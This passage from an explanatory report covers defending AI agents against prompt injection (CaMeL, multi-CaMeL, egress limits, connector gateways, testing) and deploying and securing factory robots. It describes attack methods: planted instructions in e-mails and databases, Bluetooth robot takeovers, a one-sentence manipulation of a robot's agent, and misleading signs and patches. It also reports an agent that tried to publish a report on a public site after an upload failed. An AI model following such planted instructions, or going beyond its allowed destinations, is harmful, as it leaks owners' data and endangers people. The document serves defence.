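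The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. The planning model has to write its program before anyone knows what the e-mail contains, so it can't adapt as freely to anything unexpected. On a benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. Developers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

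Those tests used no rules about where data may go. *SPA* (2026), a similar system for agents that handle a series of requests, shows that such rules can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Without them, the agent completed 53% of tasks on AgentDojo, and only four attacks succeeded. With them, no attack succeeded in 949 runs, but the agent completed only 29% of tasks. The system stopped about half of the runs before they started, usually because the plan used text from an untrusted source as an input to a sensitive tool.

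An invoice agent would run into this constantly, because its job is to read amounts in suppliers' documents and pay them. The company can avoid much of the problem by using the invoice only to find the matching order. It then takes the amount and the bank account from its own records and sends any invoice that doesn't match to a person. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found in a computer analysis that giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can also reduce how much work such rules block. Using more agents also limits how far the labels spread, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

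### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A planted instruction in the database had no effect on the first two agents. But the coordinator included text from the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the summary to both the colleague and the attacker.

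The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted text. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

In tests with five models and 949 attacks on each, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though stronger attacks might have succeeded. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. A company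 that already uses CaMeL therefore has little reason not to add the second input.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes a program with branches for the different things that might appear, and a separate vision model reads the screen. The system stops if a check suggests that an attacker has interfered with what the vision model sees.

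### Restricting where data can go

Even if the model follows an injected instruction, the data can stay inside the company if the agent has no way to send it out. The simplest approach is to block all outgoing connections except the few that the task needs. Vaughan (2026) notes that the sandbox of OpenAI's Codex command-line tool blocks network access by default. The invoice agent might need only the invoice system, the payment service and the mail server. But it then can't look up a supplier's new website until someone adds the site to the allowed list.

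A list of approved sites can still be too broad. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Companies whose programmers use that site every day would probably approve it. The permission classifier blocked the upload, and it now checks whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends anything there. Restricting the company's own network doesn't affect an agent that runs on the provider's servers, as ShadowLeak showed. The company then has to ask the provider to restrict the agent's connections, or keep sensitive mail away from the agent.

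### Checking at the affected system

The final defence is in the system that the action would change. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. In its example, a coding agent finds text in a repository telling it to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent may follow the instruction, but the repository's rules reject the change. Likewise, the payment service can refuse to pay an account that isn't in the supplier's record, whether a planted instruction, a software bug or a dishonest clerk caused the request.

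The protection depends entirely on the rules. A payment service that enforces only a spending limit will pay a false invoice below the limit. Strict rules also block some legitimate work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a system that checks every tool call against the authority a person delegated to the agent. Even with simulated approval of actions that needed a person's consent, the agent completed 8.6 percentage points less of its work on AgentDojo.

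For an agent that handles money or personal data, checks at the affected system and limits on outgoing connections matter most, because they work even when the model is fooled. CaMeL is worth using despite its drawbacks if an agent has to access private data, read text from outsiders and send messages. Training and screening reduce the number of attacks that reach these defenses, but Rehberger's result is a good reason not to rely on training and screening alone.

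### When a trusted connector changes

A tool can be the source of the attack. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools can take actions as well as look things up. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and some include their own programs. Pirch and colleagues note that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

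Checking a tool once isn't enough. Suppose the company approves a delivery tracker that can only look up delivery dates. Six months later, the supplier adds an action that lets customers change the delivery address. Even if the supplier means well, the new action appears in the agent's list of tools, and an instruction planted in an e-mail could lead the agent to redirect a shipment.

An inventory lets the company notice this. For each connector, it records the owner, the agents that may use it, the actions it offers and the effect of each. Whenever the connector's list of actions changes, a gateway between the agent and the connector compares it with the inventory. The old lookup keeps working, but the gateway blocks the new action until the owner has reviewed it. The owner also has to check what the agent could do by combining the new action with its other tools.

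The gateway should also report changes to the descriptions of existing tools. The harness puts those descriptions in the model's prompt, so whoever controls a description can place instructions there.

An inventory won't show that a connector's behaviour has changed if its name stays the same. A connector that runs on its supplier's servers could start copying every query to someone else without any change to its list of actions. Narrow permissions limit the damage because a connector that receives only order numbers can't leak contracts. They also limit the damage after a token theft like Drift's. OpenAI recommends preferring skills the organisation owns to unvetted downloads, and keeping a way to disable a connector in an emergency.

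### What to test before launch

The company can start with ready-made tests. UK AISI's *CodeIPI* gives a coding agent 35 tasks with planted instructions and 10 harmless ones, in a sandbox with dummy secrets and no network connection. Gray Swan has published its testing software and 95 attacks. Passing such a test is only a minimum, because by the rule of three a perfect score on 35 tasks is compatible with a failure rate of about 9%, and attackers can read published tests too.

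The company also needs tests of its own set-up. For the invoice agent, these could include:

- **Planted instructions.** Testers put harmless instructions everywhere an outsider can write, including e-mails, attachments and supplier names. They also put them in tool descriptions and in any notes the agent keeps, because, as Vaughan points out, an instruction that an agent stores can try again in every later session. They then check whether any dummy secrets have left the company.
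- **A fully compromised model.** Testers skip the model and send the tool calls an attacker would want, using the agent's own credentials. They try to pay a new account, open another supplier's contract and write to an unknown address.
- **A changed connector.** Testers add a write action to a copy of a read-only connector and check that the gateway blocks it.
- **Ordinary work.** Testers run normal invoices with every defence switched on, and count how many fail or need a person.

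The test of a compromised model takes the least effort and is probably the most informative. A model may resist an injection 99 times and follow it the next time, but a fixed rule in the payment service gives the same result for the same request every time. If testers directly request a payment to an unknown account and it goes through, the company should fix the payment service before spending more time on the model.

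## Putting an AI-controlled robot to work in a factory

A payment service can refuse an agent's request before any money moves. A robot's safety-rated control can stop the machine, but it cannot detect whether the robot has picked up the right crate or is about to drop it. Deployers partly compensate for this limit by choosing where the robot works. They usually start manual work in a closed setting, a workplace whose operator controls the layout, the objects and the people present.

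### What a closed setting provides

The Robot Report's *Humanoid and Siemens proof of concept shows the way to industrial deployments* (2026) describes a typical example. The London robotics company Humanoid took its HMND 01, a two-armed robot on wheels, to a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot lifted totes (reusable crates) off a stack, carried them to a conveyor and put them down where staff could collect them.

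The factory made this job much easier than it would be elsewhere. The totes came in only two sizes and factory lighting hardly changes, which helps because a learned policy is most reliable when its cameras show something close to its training data. The robot also went back and forth between the same two points, so there was little it could bump into. Humanoid knew the task well enough in advance to build a "physical twin" of it for testing, and spent only two weeks on site.

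A factory's operator also decides who comes near the robot. Staff can learn where to stand and how to stop the machine, and the public stays out. If the robot gets stuck, a technician can reach it within minutes. If it keeps clipping a rack, the operator can move the rack, whereas the operator of a delivery robot can't rearrange the pavement.

A factory robot's failure rate can be measured quickly because the robot repeats the same task. A robot that moves 60 totes an hour makes 480 moves in an eight-hour shift, so it could make 3,000 moves in just over six shifts. If none failed, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.1% with about 95% confidence. The result would apply only to those totes in that building, but that is where the company wants to use the robot.

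### What robots have done so far

Most of the evidence on humanoid robots in industry comes from the companies involved. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* covers a project in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) covers the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), a blog post on Agility's stock-market filing and investor slides, adds a success rate for that warehouse.

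| | HMND 01 at Siemens | Figure 02 at BMW | Digit at GXO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Trial, finished | Pilot, finished | Paid service |
| Task | Move totes from a stack to a conveyor | Load sheet metal for welding | Move totes between mobile robots, a conveyor and the floor |
| Duration | Two weeks on site | 11 months, 1,250 hours of running | Contract since June 2024 |
| Output | 60 totes an hour | 90,000 parts | 100,000 totes by November 2025 |
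| Success rate | Above 90% | Target above 99%, result unpublished | About 98% "while on-task" |
| Human help | Unpublished | Target of zero, result unpublished | Unpublished |

The eight hours reported for the Erlangen robot are uptime. Humanoid puts its continuous autonomous work at more than 30 minutes, or about 30 moves. A robot that failed one move in ten at random would complete 30 moves without a failure only about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). That would still happen occasionally over two weeks, so the figure may describe a good half-hour rather than a typical one. Alternatively, the true success rate may have been well above 90%, or the robot may have recovered from some failures by itself. Siemens repeats the main figures but doesn't give a count of failures.

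At BMW, the robot loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour. It loaded three parts at a time, so it completed a load every 150 seconds on average, while the job required a cycle of 84 seconds. It may have spent much of its time waiting for the line. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift has 240 loads, and a 99% success rate would mean two or three failed loads. To meet that target with no human help, the robot would have had to correct its own mistakes, but Figure doesn't report whether it did.

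The running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or about half of the 11 months. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to BMW, a Figure robot at the plant only practised outside production hours until March 2025. It then began working in live production, but as a single robot doing one limited task. In February, Figure's chief executive had already described a "fleet" performing "end-to-end operations". Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) later reported two robots.

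GXO's contract is better evidence of demand because GXO is paying. GXO (2024) signed a multi-year agreement to use Digit as a service after a pilot in late 2023. But the volume of work is small. Digit took about 17 months to move 100,000 totes, which one robot working at the Erlangen pace could move in 208 eight-hour shifts. Agility lists three robots at GXO, so they were slow or idle much of the time, unless most of them arrived late. GXO was still quoting the 100,000 figure in October 2026, which leaves nearly a year of work unaccounted for.

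Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility earned \$174,362 from all its customers in the first half of 2026. One customer, the German parts maker Schaeffler, said in July that three of Agility's Digit robots were working in its US plants, while Agility's slides show eight. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that humanoids haven't yet paid for themselves at GXO and probably won't for a couple of years.

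The strongest published success rate is from China, where PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error and shortened the cycle for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.13%. The trial covered only one shift, so it can't show how the robot copes with worn grippers or a new batch of parts.

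By late 2026 there were far more robots in announcements than at work:

- Humanoid (2026) has a binding agreement with Schaeffler for a four-digit number of wheeled robots by 2032. The first phase runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German plants. At Herzogenaurach the robots will handle boxes. At Schweinfurt, three months of demonstrations and integration tests come before three months on site.
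- Schaeffler also plans to use 1,000 AEON robots from Hexagon, as Koetsier (2026), in *Hexagon Is Putting 1,000 Humanoid Robots In Schaeffler Factories*, reports.
- GXO expects to put Digit into two more warehouses from early 2027. It may also take up to 1,000 Apollo robots from Apptronik over four years, but only if trials starting in 2027 meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).
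- Tesla has started making its Optimus robot and could ship it to customers in 2027, according to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*.

Schaeffler already has six humanoid robots on an assembly line at its new plant in Taicang, China (Monika, 2026, *Schaeffler opens Taicang factory integrating humanoid robot production and training*). They do an unusually wide range of jobs: carrying, sorting, press-fitting, inspecting and packing parts.

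Even a pilot takes a long time to prepare. BMW Group prepared to pilot the AEON robot at its Leipzig plant with a theoretical evaluation, laboratory tests and a test deployment in December 2025. It planned another test for April 2026 and the pilot for that summer.

### How many failures people have to clear

Even at a 90% success rate, someone has to deal with the 10% of moves that fail. The table below assumes 480 moves per shift and three minutes of a person's time to clear each failure. The last column also assumes that an attendant spends at most half the shift on failures, because robots often get stuck at the same time.

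| Success rate | Failures per shift | Time spent clearing them | Robots per attendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1 |
| 98% | About 10 | 29 minutes | 8 |
| 99% | About 5 | 14 minutes | 16 |
| 99.9% | One every two shifts | 1.5 minutes | 166 |

Going from 90% to 99% means the robot needs only occasional attention instead of its own helper. The robot also loses output if it stops during each repair. At 90%, it would then average 1.3 minutes per move and complete about 370 moves instead of 480, unless the reported rate of 60 moves an hour already includes such stops.

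Retrying helps robots as it does software agents. If the robot notices 80% of its failed moves and tries each of those again, with the same 90% chance of success, a person has to handle only about 13 failures per shift. Retrying works for a missed grip, but not for a tote that has spilled on the floor.

### Keeping people out of the way

Each failure also brings someone close to the robot. Before installing a robot, a company carries out a risk assessment that covers repairs and jams as well as normal work. The assessment lists the ways the robot could hurt someone and estimates, for each, how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and how easily they could get away. For a tote-moving robot, the list would include collisions, fingers caught against the conveyor and falling totes. At 90% success, the person who clears the 48 failures is probably in the most danger.

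The company first tries to remove each hazard, for example by using lighter totes. It then adds fences or safety-rated controls, and relies on warnings and training only for the risk that remains. A fence with an interlocked gate is the simplest protection, because opening the gate cuts the robot's power whatever the AI model is doing. But someone then has to open the gate and restart the robot after every failure, and people can't use the space inside.

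Without a fence, sensors have to detect a person early enough for the robot to stop first. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, gives a formula for the distance this requires. Humanoid Liability, a website on humanoid safety law, notes that ISO has since merged the specification into ISO 10218-2:2025. In slightly simplified notation, the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

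Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time the sensors and controller take to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and $B$ is the distance it covers while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

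Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the speed the specification assumes if nothing measures it. The robot moves at 1.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.4 seconds and 0.3 metres to stop. With 0.2 metres for reach and 0.15 metres for the two measurement errors,

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.5 + 1.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.6 \text{ metres}.$$

The person walks half of this distance before the robot stops. If the robot slows to 250 millimetres a second and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to about 0.65 metres. A robot can therefore keep working near people by slowing down as they approach.

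At full speed, each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.31 metres to the distance needed for a safe stop. A vision-language-action model that runs at six steps a second, like OpenVLA, would add about half a metre if the stop had to wait for one of its steps. The model might also fail to recognise a person crouching behind a stack of totes. A laser scanner wired to its own fail-safe controller avoids both problems, provided nobody has tampered with it.

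Another method allows contact but limits the robot's force and speed to levels that shouldn't injure anyone. These limits must account for what the robot is carrying, because even a slow, low-force arm can cut someone with a sheet of metal. For a similar reason, the 2025 standard refers to collaborative applications and no longer to collaborative robots.

### Why cutting the power doesn't make a humanoid safe

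These methods rely on the robot being safe once it stops, but as Ding and colleagues pointed out, a walking humanoid falls over without power. The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers such machines, which need active control to keep their balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

The fall itself can be dangerous. If a rigid rod of height $h$ topples from standing, its top hits the floor at $\sqrt{3gh}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.75 metres, that is about 7.2 metres per second, nearly 30 times the reduced-speed limit for industrial robots. A humanoid has joints and may crumple, but it weighs far more than a rod and may be holding a full tote.

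If the robot instead keeps its motors on until it has steadied itself or squatted, the maker has to show that the balancing software hardly ever fails. Such reliability is much harder to show for a learned policy than for a relay that cuts the power. No software can keep the robot standing if its battery or a knee motor fails.

People therefore also have to stay out of reach of a falling robot. Suppose a humanoid walks at one metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs one second and half a metre to come to a steady stand. With the same allowances as before, the separation distance is about 2.7 metres. The formula doesn't account for falling. Adding the robot's height of 1.75 metres brings the total to nearly 4.5 metres. In a warehouse, that could mean keeping everyone else out of the robot's aisle.

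A robot on a broad wheeled base avoids most of this because it normally stays upright without power. Factory floors are flat, so it loses little by not having legs. HMND 01 has wheels, and so will all the robots in Humanoid's agreement with Schaeffler.

Agility is trying to solve the problem for robots with legs. In September 2026 it presented Digit 5, which can work among staff without physical barriers, according to Loupia's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler* (2026). Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls this a milestone for the industry. So far it is a design goal, and the robot has no safety record. Agility has built about ten of the robots and expects general sales to start at the end of 2027. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that GXO's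 new sites will start with the older Digit 4, so GXO will presumably have to keep people away from those robots.

### The missing safety standard

The two parts of ISO 10218, revised in 2025, are the current standards for industrial robots and their installation. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, humanoids need another standard because ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance themselves.

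ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill this gap. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, which national standards bodies comment on before a wider vote. Novanta, a parts supplier that belongs to the working group, says drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in mid-2028. Humanoid Liability estimates that it will be published in 2027. Either way, the thousand-robot rollouts will probably start before the standard is ready or soon after.

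Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating robots into workplaces, which a deployer will need at least as much. The draft also excludes extreme conditions such as freezers. In *GXO CEO* (Brady, 2026), Kelleher says GXO is working on humanoids for freezers at minus 32 degrees, so even the finished standard may not cover those robots.

According to Robot Today, China's complete national standard for humanoids certifies the robot's intelligence, while North America certifies the workspace. A Chinese certificate therefore wouldn't establish that an American factory's layout is safe. Until ISO finishes, a cautious deployer can carry out the risk assessment that ISO 10218 requires and assume that the humanoid may fall anywhere it can walk.

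### Conventional machines and the cost of stoppages

Many of the conditions that help an AI-controlled robot also suit conventional automation. If totes always arrive in the same place, a fixed arm or a longer conveyor can probably move them faster than one a minute without a learned model. At Spartanburg, ordinary six-axis robots did the welding after Figure's robot had loaded the parts. In the 2026 press release *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (Torka), BMW calls humanoids a complement to existing automation.

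GXO seems to have the same priorities. It will introduce mobile pallet robots, robot arms and automatic sorting equipment at major US sites from early 2027, according to 商傳媒's Taiwanese news report *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Its order for Apollo humanoid robots still depends on trials, even though the robot has reached 96% of the human baseline in warehouse tests such as gathering parts into kits.

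An AI-controlled robot makes more sense for jobs that vary too much for a fixed machine. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes an example from the company's next project with BMW, in which its new robot sorts parts into the order the assembly line needs. Parts may arrive shifted, rotated or partly hidden, and Figure argues that fixed automation can't handle this. The argument is plausible, though Figure has an interest in making it and calls the work a first demonstration. Logistics companies also have a reason to want flexible machines, because equipment built for one client's goods may be useless when that client leaves.

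The hourly price of this flexibility depends on how much the robot works. Agility has told investors that one robot might bring in \$500,000 over five years, or \$100,000 a year. Its largest order, for 1,000 robots over three years, comes to about the same amount per robot, although the buyer is a related company and the order depends on milestones. At that price, with 250 working days a year, the customer pays \$50 an hour if the robot works one eight-hour shift a day and \$25 if it works two. The customer also pays for the time people spend helping the robot. At a 90% success rate, it needs 2.4 hours of help per shift, so even if it works as fast as a person, it saves at most 70% of a worker's time.

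Another objection is that factories are a poor place to experiment, because a small fault can stop a whole production line. Suppose a stopped line costs \$2,000 a minute (an invented figure) and each failure takes three minutes to clear. A robot that handles 240 loads a shift with a 99% success rate would then cause stoppages costing \$14,400 a shift, far more than it could save.

A buffer lets the robot stop briefly without holding up other work. If ten totes are waiting on the conveyor and staff use one a minute, the robot can stop for ten minutes before they run out. A failure then takes only a few minutes of an attendant's time. This may be why so much early work consists of moving totes and boxes, and why Figure's robot practised outside production hours before it loaded parts for a working line. Drives & Controls (2026) reports that Schaeffler will measure availability, reliability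 and serviceability in the first phase with Humanoid, which should show whether stoppages are a serious problem.

### Robotaxis, home robots and theme parks

AI-controlled robots can also work outside closed settings. Robotaxis carry passengers through ordinary traffic, among children, cyclists and drivers who haven't been trained to share the road with them. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

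Waymo has recreated some of the advantages of a factory. It maps an area in detail before offering rides there, and it defines the streets, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive. Remote staff can respond when a car requests guidance, and one company runs the whole fleet. But Waymo can't control other people on the road, and preparing its cars to deal with them took more than a decade of testing.

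Few factory jobs could bring in enough money to cover that much testing. A company can sell the same driving skill millions of times, but a robot that loads one welding fixture is useful in only a few places. For those jobs, controlling the robot's surroundings is much cheaper than preparing it for anything that might happen.

A car also has a fairly safe way to stop, because it can pull over and stay upright. But stopping can still cause problems when many cars need help at once. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, some Waymo cars blocked the road while they waited for remote staff. A factory with one attendant for 16 robots could face the same problem on a smaller scale.

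Home robots lack the closed setting and years of testing that factory robots can have. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour managed 9%, so progress has been fast. Some households might accept a robot that fails almost half the time when the result is a harmless mistake, such as a badly folded towel. But a robot could also injure a toddler by falling on them, and a home has no technician or safety officer.

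Humanoid robots may already be more common in public venues than in factories. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub, with most of the growth in theme parks, shops and other public venues. Alex Zhou, who founded the robot company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand do real work and most of the rest are for entertainment.

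Early deployment is concentrated in closed settings only if we count just the robots that do useful manual work. A robot that waves at visitors can do its job badly without much harm, but its operator still has to keep visitors far enough away that it can't fall on them.

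## Securing robots and the networks they run on

Keeping people at a distance protects them from a robot that falls or drops a tote, but it protects them less from an intruder who takes control of the robot and walks it towards them. A robot is also a computer with cameras, radios and often a connection to its maker, so the deployer has to secure it like any other computer on the network.

### Where an intruder can get in

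| Exposed point | What an intruder could gain | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range radio, such as Bluetooth for setting up Wi-Fi | Full control from nearby, and a route to other robots | Different keys for each robot, and a radio that staff can switch off |
| Remote operation | Control of the robot's movements and a live view of the site | Sessions that staff on site must open and that expire |
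| Cloud service | Access to every robot the service manages | Ownership checks, and robots that can work without the cloud |
| Software updates | Control that survives a restart | Updates signed by the maker and tested before installation |
| Cameras and microphones | Recordings of staff, products and the building | Blocking all outgoing connections except those the job needs |
| The model that interprets speech and images | Wrong movements or constant stops, without breaking into any computer | Fixed limits outside the model, and no orders from signs or unidentified voices |

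Most of these weaknesses also affect office computers and home cameras. But a hacked camera can't hit anyone.

### What researchers found in Unitree robots

Most of the public evidence is about Unitree, a Chinese company that makes humanoid and four-legged robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. The lack of similar reports about more expensive robots therefore doesn't show that they are safer.

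In April 2025, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* described a hidden way into one Unitree robot. Unitree replied that newer models, including the Go2 robot dog and its humanoids, were unaffected. In September, researchers disclosed a different flaw in those newer models. The robots shared built-in keys for the Bluetooth connection that sets up Wi-Fi, so anyone nearby who knew the keys could take full control. A hijacked robot could then take over others within range.

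The researchers had contacted Unitree in May. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory by the security group AHA!, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. After the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes, but AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates didn't address this flaw.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1 humanoid and monitored its network traffic. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* reports that the robot sent audio, visual and spatial data to outside servers without telling the user. Unitree disputes this, saying in Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw Update Imminent* that its robots are offline by default and, once connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status. IEEE Spectrum describes the finding more cautiously, saying the data could include sound and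 images. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, sells robot security and so has an interest in such findings, but a deployer can check them by recording its own robot's traffic.

A second way to take over the G1 emerged in August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of the robot via Bluetooth, partly because Unitree's cloud service would unlock a robot's key for any account, not just the owner's. Laflamme showed that one G1 could attack another, but had only two robots to test, so nobody knows how far an attack would spread through a warehouse.

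Unitree fixed the cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme \$5,000, a much better response than in 2025. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to fix. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists software versions up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that no one had confirmed a version that fixed the flaws when Laflamme published the findings.

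Updates can be a weak point. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that an outsider could obtain the key protecting Unitree's updates and alter them, although there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered update into the normal update process. A digital signature would prevent this because the robot would need only a public key to check an update, and the key that creates signatures would stay with the maker.

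A hacked robot can physically endanger people. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports a demonstration in which Shipei Qu of the security company Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its handheld controller and rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist. A stop command from that controller would presumably have failed too, so staff need a way to cut the power that doesn't go through the robot's main computer.

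Darknavy's researchers could also attack the robot through its AI model. Qu's conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit* describes how the team used one spoken or typed sentence to manipulate the robot's built-in agent and then ran their own commands with full privileges. The agent evidently had a way to get far more access than it needed for conversation.

These are all demonstrations by researchers. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches quoted a review that had found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids. This is only weak reassurance, because so few robots are doing useful work.

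### Signs, patterns and false alarms

An attacker can also misdirect a robot without breaking into it. In 2024, a program called RoboPAIR generated prompts that got robots controlled by language models to accept harmful requests, but the attacker needed a way to give the robot instructions. In more recent experiments, researchers changed only what the robot saw or heard.

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They gave three models photographs of the table and asked each for a plan. The notes misdirected Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% of trials, GPT-4o in 27% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5%. A note reading "Have a nice day!" and plain labels such as "Default fruit basket" had no effect, but a note presented as an operator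 override succeeded 80% of the time on average.

Attacks succeeded more often against all three models when the command stated the sorting rule, apparently because this gave the notes a rule to replace. Telling the models to ignore text in the scene lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o only to 6.7%. Covering all text in the image before it reached the model stopped every attack, but a warehouse robot often has to read labels. It would be better to have a separate barcode reader pass on only the tote's number.

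A sign can even lead a model to proceed despite a danger it has detected. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed an obstacle in front of a small robotic vehicle and added a printed sign telling it to proceed. GPT-4o decided to drive on in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with it to the side, compared with 4% without a sign. In one explanation, the model mentioned a possible collision but interpreted the sign as meaning that it was safe to move. The researchers scored these decisions from photographs taken by the vehicle's camera.

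Patterns that mean nothing to a person can also redirect a robot. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a real robot arm was told to pick up a toy bee. With a specially designed pattern on the wall, it picked up a watch instead in 8 of 15 trials. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 75%.

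An attacker doesn't need access to the robot's own model. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a 25-centimetre patch using one robot model and tested it on others in simulation. One, LaWAM, completed 99% of its tasks normally and about 42% with the patch under an object it had to handle. Moving the patch let the attacker choose which object the robot would fail to handle. A random patch also cut the success rate of the model used for the design from 95.5% to 62%. A new poster or a patterned box could therefore make a robot fail without any attacker, and the deployer should test for that too.

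Developers can train models to resist such patterns. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the part of the model that processes images, which adds no delay when the robot runs. As with prompt injection, attackers can still design new patterns against the retrained model.

Sound creates a more awkward problem, because a robot is supposed to stop when someone shouts a warning. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short warnings into the speech transcripts of simulated household robots. The phrase "robot must stop immediately" halted the robots in 34% of trials, and warnings during longer conversations halted them up to 98% of the time. Two different warnings worked at least twice as well as the same one repeated, probably because the models treated them as independent evidence of an emergency.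 Instructions that made the models more sceptical of audio also made them respond less to real hazards.

In a factory, the company can avoid much of this trade-off by giving staff emergency stop buttons and using sensors to detect people. These protect staff even if the model ignores unidentified voices. Someone pinned out of reach of a button would still need to shout, so portable stop buttons may be worth the expense.

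### Why factory networks are hard to secure

Robots become part of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Much of this equipment is old. A controller may have been designed for an isolated network and accept commands from any device that can reach it. Replacing the controller could mean replacing the machine it runs.

Factories also have few chances to install security updates. An office computer can restart overnight, but a production line may stop for maintenance only twice a year, so an update released at a random time waits three months on average. At the hypothetical \$2,000 a minute used earlier, an extra half-hour stop would cost \$60,000. The operator then has to check that the update hasn't changed the machine's timing.

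Office security usually puts confidentiality first, while factories put safety and availability (keeping equipment running) first. An office that detects a suspicious log-in can lock the account and investigate, but locking an operator out of a furnace's controls could be more dangerous than the intruder. An attacker who can only stop robots learns little, but may still do serious damage to the business.

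### Dividing the network into zones

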